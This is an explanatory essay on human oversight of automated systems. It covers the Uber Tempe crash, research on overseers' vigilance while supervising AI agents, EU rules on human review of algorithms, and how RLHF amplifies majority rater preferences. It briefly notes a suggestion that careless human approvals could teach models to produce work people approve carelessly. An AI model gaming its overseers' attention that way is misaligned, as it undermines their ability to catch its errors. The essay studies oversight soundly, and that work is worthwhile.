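| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
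|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
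| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Starts to steer left |
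| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The software had more than five seconds of data on Herzberg but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

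### What Uber left to the driver

Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there, so they limited how suddenly the software could brake and how hard, to about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond these limits, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the driver had a chance to take over. It did not warn the driver when that second began. If the collision was still unavoidable within the limits when the second ended, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

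Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

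These choices left the driver as the main protection in an emergency. Uber told drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. NTSB investigators found that streetlights lit Herzberg's path and that nothing blocked the driver's view of her. They estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

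That estimate may be slightly generous. Someone driving an ordinary car brakes on seeing a pedestrian ahead, but a safety driver must also judge whether the software is about to brake, and Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent. A driver who saw Herzberg immediately might reasonably have waited a moment for the car to slow down, even though there was little time to spare.

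Vasquez wasn't watching the road. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. On the same stretch of road on the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

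Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to the driver. The company said a new tablet had simplified the recording and that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg and would very likely have noticed the television show.

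A camera inside the car recorded the driver, but managers rarely watched the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had received a performance award a few months before the crash.

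### Why watching is hard

Thirty-five years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why this kind of job tends to fail. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed industrial plants and aircraft. Their designers often considered human operators unreliable but still relied on them for whatever was too hard to automate.

The difficulty of monitoring was well known by then. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals during long watches. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. In a two-hour session, they missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. Bainbridge concluded from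 such studies that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

Mackworth's participants were trying to see every jump, and one came every two and a half minutes on average. Safety drivers had far fewer events to catch. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software in control. On nearly all such trips, a driver who glanced away would have come to no harm, which is how learned carelessness develops. The NTSB describes Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", a closely related idea.

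Mackworth's finding that attention fades after half an hour explains only part of her behaviour. Her phone was streaming before the car reached a public road, so she had apparently come to treat watching as optional. Shorter shifts would help a tired driver but might do little about this habit. A supervisor who regularly watched the footage could have stopped it.

A driver who looks up also needs time to understand the situation before she can regain control. Bainbridge observed that people who run a process by hand build up a picture of its current state and where it is heading. Plant operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what was happening. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information. Researchers describe such a person as "out of the loop" and lacking "situation awareness". Vasquez had about one second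 to see Herzberg, understand what was happening and choose a response, and she began to steer just before the impact.

Bainbridge's third concern was that experienced operators lose their skill without practice. They gradually go from making a few smooth adjustments to overcorrecting like beginners, which makes the process swing back and forth around its target. Automation removes the easy parts of the job, so operators get little practice and then have to handle the hardest cases. The Tempe crash is not evidence for this mechanism, because the NTSB ruled out inexperience and lack of knowledge as causes, and nothing suggests that Vasquez had lost the skill to brake.

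### Remedies for a fast failure

For rare events that need a quick response, Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms. Vasquez did respond to one about 19 minutes before the crash, taking control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. A similar warning when the software first detected Herzberg might have given Vasquez enough time to react. But the software had not identified Herzberg as a hazard at that point, and if it had sounded an alarm for every object it couldn't classify reliably, drivers would probably have learned to ignore the alarms.

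Bainbridge was stricter about failures that develop within a few seconds. She argued that they need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. By this standard, Uber's reliance on a person to intervene in the last second would have been a design error even if every driver had been conscientious.

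After the crash, Uber stopped holding back emergency braking and kept the Volvo's safety systems on. It put a second person back in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Drivers could spend no more than four hours per shift behind the wheel, with a break after two. NTSB judged that these measures began to address the problem. By then, however, Uber had limited its tests to a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, so the tests offer little evidence of how well the measures would work elsewhere.

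Human drivers can still make a test car safer. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers too often treat variation in human performance as a fault to eliminate, when most of their safety measures depend on people's ability to adapt. In an earlier incident, another Uber driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane, and hit a parked car instead. A system that followed only its planned responses might have done worse.

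### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency doesn't assign legal blame. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

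The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had only limited control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish drew the idea partly from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. She argued that in both cases attention settled on the operators' mistakes rather than on the systems that had shaped them.

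Elish's term fits Tempe only partly, because Vasquez had more control than it suggests. She had working brakes, a clear view and a rule against using her phone, and an attentive driver would probably have prevented the death or made the impact less severe. But she had no say in the braking delay, the disabled Volvo systems, the loss of the second crew member or the failure to watch the footage. Uber knew that some drivers used their phones, and it still designed a car that depended on the driver's attention for safety in an emergency. Both were at fault, Vasquez for looking away and Uber for making that lapse so dangerous, but only Vasquez faced criminal punishment.

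A company in this position also has less reason to improve. If the driver's conviction appears to explain the crash, the company can replace the driver and leave the job unchanged.

### Does overseeing AI agents wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise agents gradually lose the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision requires. The supervisor is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. As the agent does more of the work, the user gets less practice and becomes less able to recognise a mistake.

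The paper reviews other people's research to argue for a position and reports no new experiment. Its best evidence covers short periods. For example, testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a coding session went on. That is a decline in attention, which a night's sleep may restore. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is separate and comes mostly from people who used AI to help with a task.

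Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) that compared colonoscopies in Poland before and after clinics introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The decline is worrying because a doctor would need this skill to catch the AI's mistakes. But the study was observational, so other changes at the clinics or among their patients could explain some of the decline.

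The remaining evidence is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite a brain-activity study of people writing essays with a language model, which they call initial evidence. They also cite interviews in which experienced developers said they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The interviews show that these developers took a risky shortcut, but not that they had once been more careful. Some of the testimony about boredom comes from a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. None of the studies the paper describes followed people supervising agents over months to test whether they got worse at finding errors.

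The long-term claim is therefore a plausible inference. Supervising might even teach some people more about a task, particularly if they investigate the agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, though it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. They also suggest that careless approvals could teach future models to produce work that people approve carelessly.

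### Keeping an overseer fit for the job

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them could adopt. Some make people think before they approve, for instance by asking them to record their own view first or say what evidence would change their mind. Others reduce the number of decisions by limiting what the agent may do without approval and grouping related actions into a single review. Employers could also schedule breaks, rotate staff, require regular practice without AI, and make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving the work.

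The support for these ideas is uneven. In an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that making people think for themselves reduced their reliance on wrong advice. Older evidence supports giving people regular practice. In a 1996 flight-simulation study, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people became better at spotting automation failures after briefly doing the automated task by hand. Bainbridge had suggested the same remedy, with a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Neither experiment involved supervising a modern AI agent, and Mitchell and colleagues don't test their combined programme.

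They also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output, much as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous commands. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake threats into baggage scans. Planted errors measure reviewers' attention directly and give them something to find. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted would reduce that problem, since they could then judge the agent by its real errors.

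Employers could instead monitor how long people spend on each review, or whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The second measure is a new proposal in the paper. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without doing the job. For example, a reviewer required to spend 30 seconds on every approval could look at something else during that time.

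### When the car asks for help

Some robotaxi services run without a safety driver. At Waymo, the largest of these in the United States, nobody has to watch each car continuously. When the software can't resolve a situation, such as an unclear lane closure, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera views and answers it or suggests a route. In February 2026, Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a US Senate committee that these assistants give guidance and do not drive the cars remotely.

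This removes much of the vigilance problem, because the assistant responds to requests instead of spending hours waiting for a rare failure. The car can often slow down or stop while it waits, which gives the assistant time to understand the scene.

Remote assistance depends on the software detecting that it needs help. In Tempe, 1.5 seconds before the impact, Uber's software had classified Herzberg as an unknown object and planned to steer around her, so nothing would have prompted a request for help. It registered an emergency 0.3 seconds later, too late for a remote assistant to look at the scene and reply. A driverless service has to leave such emergencies to the software, as Bainbridge recommended for fast failures, and it no longer has a safety driver who might notice what the software misses.

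Remote assistants can also receive too many requests at once. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The outage produced so many requests that some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A team sized for the usual number of requests may be too small when a citywide failure affects many cars together.

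## Officials who review an algorithm's decisions

An official who reviews an algorithm's assessment of a person usually has more time than a safety driver, but mistakes are harder to see. The software scores people who apply for benefits or loans, defendants awaiting trial, and parents reported for child neglect. An official sees the score and decides whether to pay, lend, release or investigate. When a lender wrongly turns someone down, no crash reveals the mistake, and nobody learns whether that person would have repaid.

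Some US courts use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely police are to arrest a defendant within two years. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. In both cases, an official makes the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) traces the appeal of this arrangement to an old conflict in public administration. Officials are supposed to apply the same rules to everyone but also respond to the circumstances of each case. Policymakers hope software will make decisions more consistent and officials will handle cases the rules don't cover.

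### The European rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Because of the word "solely", the rule may not apply if an official takes part, so an organisation could try to avoid it by adding somebody who signs whatever the software recommends. The UK's data-protection regulator has said that Article 22 still covers decisions rubber-stamped in this way.

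In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a gap in Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, Article 22 would not have protected the applicant against either company, since the lender could say its staff had made the decision and SCHUFA could say it had made none. An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 merely by having an official review the software's output. But the court did not specify how often that official must depart from the score before the rule stops applying.

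Organisations also have an incentive to mention a human without explaining what the person does. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) name this practice after greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how little they harm the environment. They also object to the word "loop". In a machine's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, so a person inside the loop can see the effect of each correction. Loan decisions usually lack this feedback, and staff who never hear what happened to the applicants they rejected can't learn from their errors.

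The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about what an overseer must be able to do. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that covers many uses in hiring, credit, education and policing. Paragraph 1 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain despite the Act's other requirements. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, usually the developer, can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

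Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be in a position to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) bring the system to a safe halt, for instance with a stop button.

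Points (a) and (c) concern the overseer's ability to understand the system, and (d) and (e) concern the power to change what it does. Point (b), which covers awareness of automation bias, requires less than it seems to. According to research that Green cites, the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output, so an overseer can know about it and still give in to it. Article 14 doesn't mention workload or conflicts of interest, though another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

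Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. An explanatory recital, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of them to be the system's operator. But two people looking at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake. The rule also has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty.

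Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed it. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, is now 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the regulation clarifies a grace period for existing systems.

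### Two objections to relying on officials

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen stress officials' discretion to disagree with the software, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining it. His first objection is that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require.

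Some reviewers believe the software too readily. Police in London judged a live facial-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. But US judges regularly depart from risk scores, often to detain people whom the tool would release. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In some experiments, explanations of how a tool reached its answer led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

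Higher detention rates show that overrides worked against the hope of detaining fewer people, but they don't show which decisions were wrong. A judge who detains someone against a tool's advice may have good reason to, since Green himself says that these tools omit considerations a judge must weigh. The racial disparity is harder to explain by these omissions.

Green's second objection is that human oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a defendant's challenge to the use of COMPAS in his sentencing. The court required warnings about the tool's flaws and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score that can't change any sentences can't improve sentencing, so there is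 no reason to use it.

The contradiction is less complete than he suggests, because a score could change the outcome of a few close cases without deciding any case by itself. But judges would have to control how much weight they give the score. In simulated decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations, and people often don't notice such changes in their own reasoning.

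Detroit provides a clearer example of a moral crumple zone. Police there arrested a man because of a facial-recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Blaming the officers protected the people who had chosen the software.

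Even a good reviewer could not make up for a tool that inaccurate. Suppose that, out of a hundred matches, an investigator accepts all four correct ones and rejects 90% of the 96 false ones. About ten false matches still get through, making up roughly 70% of those accepted. A second, equally good reviewer whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's would reduce that to about 19%. Buying a more accurate system or not using one would be better. Green prefers a ban on police facial recognition because he thinks the surveillance would be unjust even if every match were correct, an objection that reviewing individual matches could not address.

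### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

An experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a tool that discriminated. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues began with 528 people in Italy and Germany, who became the "applicants". They added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, then played a game in which another player lent them money and they chose how much to repay.

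The researchers trained hiring models to predict who would do well at the sums, and lending models to predict who would repay more. For each task, a "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It favoured men strongly and Germans less so. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. In the researchers' own checks, it was about 85% accurate, compared with about 92% for the generic model.

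Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants twelve times. 460 worked without AI, 474 saw recommendations from the fair model and 477 from the generic one. The researchers told those with AI which model they had, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

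Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whichever model it came from. Picking at random would have matched the advice about half the time. Even this weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic model, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

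Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched those preferences. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This is a difficulty for Article 14, which relies on oversight to address risks to fundamental rights that remain after other measures.

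However, the result depends partly on the incentives. Most participants would have earned more by always following either model, and their pay did not reward fairness. Follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants suggest that the same pressure exists at work. These participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair, and wanted better guidance on when to override a recommendation. The professionals most clearly lacked a fitting intention, since they knew that the generic model could discriminate and were free to ignore it.

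People may follow biased advice more closely when they have little else to distinguish the candidates. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and participants' choices reflected the bias in simulated AI suggestions.

### Call workers with faulty scores

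Workers on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline did much better. They decide whether a report of neglect or abuse warrants an investigation, and since August 2016 software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 to help. A fault in the software made some scores wrong, for example because database queries returned zeros instead of the real entries. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and others on which the workers had no decision to make, leaving 11,802.

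Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but the workers often recognised when one was much too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation in almost 60% of cases if the correct score was higher, and in about 30% otherwise. Families whose correct score put them in the highest-risk group were about as likely to be investigated even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

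The results of home visits supported these decisions. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers later provided services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The software flagged the highest-risk calls as "mandatory," and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged by mistake, though some of the families flagged by mistake may have needed an investigation for reasons the score didn't cover. Below the highest range, there was little sign that workers discounted inflated scores. They may have feared missing a child in danger more than making an unnecessary visit.

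The workers used the scores and still rejected many of the wrong ones. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Ignoring the software and relying on what they already knew could explain some of the rejections, but it would not explain this increase.

De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly compared the workers' decisions with the score that the software should have shown, so the study is better evidence about faults in the calculation than about faults in the model itself. A worker who works out the correct score from the records also reproduces any bias in the model. In a separate analysis, the researchers found that the tool had not significantly changed racial disparities.

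### What the call workers had

The call workers heard the call, which the software did not use. They could also look up the correct entries in the county's records where the software had used zeros. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they had time to check. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe these conditions helped, but a study of past decisions can't separate their effects.

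In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the professionals saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic model used. They could disagree with it only by weighing those facts differently, so their own prejudices could easily influence their decisions. The call workers, however, could disagree because they had information that the software lacked.

Judges usually have independent information and real discretion, yet according to Green, their overrides have often made things worse. This may be because judges risk public blame if they release someone who commits another crime, while the harm of detaining a harmless person is harder to see. Allegheny's workers probably felt a similar pressure, which would fit their weaker record on inflated scores.

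Green also argues that governments give overseers a nearly impossible job, because they adopt algorithms for predicting better than people and then ask people to check the predictions. A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, cited by Wilson and colleagues, gives this some support. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI was not. But these are averages, and someone who predicts less well overall can still catch a particular error, as the call workers did, if they have information that the software lacks.

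This advantage could fade as new workers join, because those who start after a tool arrives may never learn to read the raw records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether these workers would catch as many errors. Adding explanations might not help. A summary of the software's inputs could have exposed the false zeros, but workers who saw it might instead have decided that they didn't need to open the records.

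### Proof before deployment

Green doesn't want governments to remove the official or to give up algorithms altogether. He wants an agency to justify a tool before using it for important decisions, in two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report showing that the tool is suitable for the decision and that people can oversee it. Some uses would be off limits whatever the evidence. For the rest, the right arrangement depends on how far the decision calls for individual judgment and how far the algorithm deserves trust:

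| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people |

An algorithm is trustworthy in this sense if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness for the task and its code, data and development are open to scrutiny. If people are to work with it, the agency must also test people and algorithm together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the staff who will use it. Green would presume that human oversight is ineffective until the agency shows that it works. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

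In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process, in which city departments must publish a report and obtain the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

It seems right that the agency bears the burden of proof, since it chooses the tool and can pay for the tests. A bank that ran the Joint Research Centre experiment before launch, for example, would learn that warning its staff about a discriminatory model wasn't enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods for checking compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. A checklist can establish that a system has an override button, but not whether people will use it when they should.

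A laboratory study can also mislead. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that call workers may treat an invented call differently from a real allegation of abuse, and that deliberately showing workers wrong scores for real families would be unethical. An agency could come closer to real conditions by giving trained staff the full records of old cases with some false scores mixed in.

Delay can also do harm, because officials make mistakes without software too. After Allegheny introduced its tool, the share of investigated cases that the county did not accept for services fell from 63% to 56%. If the tool caused this drop, a long approval process would have led to more unnecessary investigations.

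Even a well-tested reviewer may be unable to detect discrimination by looking at one case at a time. A recruiter who prefers a man to a woman may have a good reason for that choice, and the bias appears only across many decisions. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which other people examine results over days or weeks and can have the system redesigned or retrained.

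### Dignity and appeal

Some defenders of human review would keep it even if it corrected few errors. *Better together* links human oversight to a view of fairness that includes accountability and empathy as well as equal treatment. The computer scientist Reuben Binns argues that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context, because a model judges each person by generalising from others. Green cites research finding that people consider it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Evidence that reviewers catch few errors doesn't refute this position, since a person may have a claim to a hearing whatever the result.

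The law professor Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision, and suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. His proposal fits best where accuracy is the main concern. It is less satisfying for decisions such as criminal sentencing or removing a child from a family, where the person affected may reasonably want somebody to listen and to answer for the decision.

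The argument from dignity doesn't support review by an official who has a few seconds for each file and signs what the software recommends, because that official isn't giving anyone a hearing. Green agrees that people should make decisions that need a lot of discretion, but he objects when an agency uses the official's presence to justify a tool that nobody would otherwise trust.

Appeals are a more practical reason to keep people involved. The legal scholar Danielle Citron warned in 2008 that automated decisions often left people without notice or a real chance to challenge them. The GDPR partly addresses this concern by giving people a right to human intervention after certain automated decisions. Green thinks this right offers weak protection because it puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, the remedy can be slow, and the reviewer may be bad at judging the software's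 output.

That last objection is less persuasive for appeals than for routine review. In an appeal, the reviewer knows someone disputes the result, and that person can supply facts the software never had, such as proof that a recorded debt belongs to someone else with the same name. Allegheny's workers had a similar advantage because they heard the call. But appeals can only correct errors that people notice and have the means to contest, and a discriminatory refusal may look like any other. The GDPR right also applies only when the decision was solely automated, so an applicant rejected by an official who copied a score may first have to prove how little the official did.

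## Raters whose judgments train the model

People who rate a language model's answers during training shape how it later answers everyone who uses it, whereas an official who reviews a risk score affects one case at a time. But the raters never see those later answers, and each rater's opinion affects the model only after software has combined it with thousands of others.

The best-known way to train a model on raters' judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a program that continued whatever text it received, into the model behind ChatGPT.

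### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a model that has learned to predict text. Developers first train it on good example answers so that it responds sensibly to requests. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the next step with the request "Please suggest a drink." The model suggests coffee in one answer and tea in another, and a rater picks the better answer. Developers collect such choices for many different requests.

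They use the choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The standard assumption is that scores and choices are related by the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ converts their difference into the probability that a rater picks A. If the scores are equal, a rater is equally likely to pick either answer. A rater picks A about 73% of the time if it scores one point higher, and about 95% of the time if it scores three points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.

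Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for the raters here because people couldn't score so many answers. Its scores are only estimates, though, and a model that pursued them without limit could end up writing strange text that happened to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and train the model to maximise:

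average score − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the starting model's. A smaller β lets the model move further from the starting model to get a higher score.

### Whose preferences survive

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these choices if A's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or ln 1.5, which is about 0.41. If training then works perfectly, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β). With two answers, this becomes:

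odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (odds of A among raters)^(1/β)

The raters' odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the starting model finds both answers equally likely, the results are:

| β | Odds of A after training | Share of the time the model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. At β = 0.1, it gives B, the answer 40% of them preferred, less than 2% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that without any penalty (β = 0), the minority's answer disappears entirely. This happens even if the raters split 51 to 49.

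The starting model also affects the result. If it gave A 10% of the time, training at β = 1 would raise this to only 14%, even though most raters prefer A. Xiao and colleagues found that starting models often strongly favoured one of two answers, so the penalty for drifting from the starting model can preserve a preference that no rater expressed. They replaced the penalty with a term that rewards varied answers. By their own measure, this reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% in one small model and 41% in another.

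Amplifying the majority view sometimes helps users. If 60% of raters recognise the correct answer to a sum and 40% make a mistake, users are better off with a model that is right 98% of the time than one that is right 60% of the time. Amplification is harmful when raters disagree because they have different needs, or when the minority knows something the majority doesn't.

A comparison also records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly. Suppose 60 raters find A slightly more useful than B, while 40 find A useless and B excellent. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins, although B would serve the group far better on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the reward model as fitted to a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. They prove that RLHF's worst-case loss of average benefit grows at least in proportion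 to how consistently raters pick an answer they only slightly prefer. Raters who hesitate over small differences reveal more about how strongly they feel. With the drift penalty, this worst-case loss can grow exponentially. They also show that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, has a much better guarantee. These results are mathematical limits and don't measure how real models behave.

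With more than two answers, fitting a single Bradley–Terry model amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). An answer's rank depends on its share of wins against all the others, so an inoffensive answer that usually wins can outrank one that most raters prefer to it.

### One rater who sees the danger

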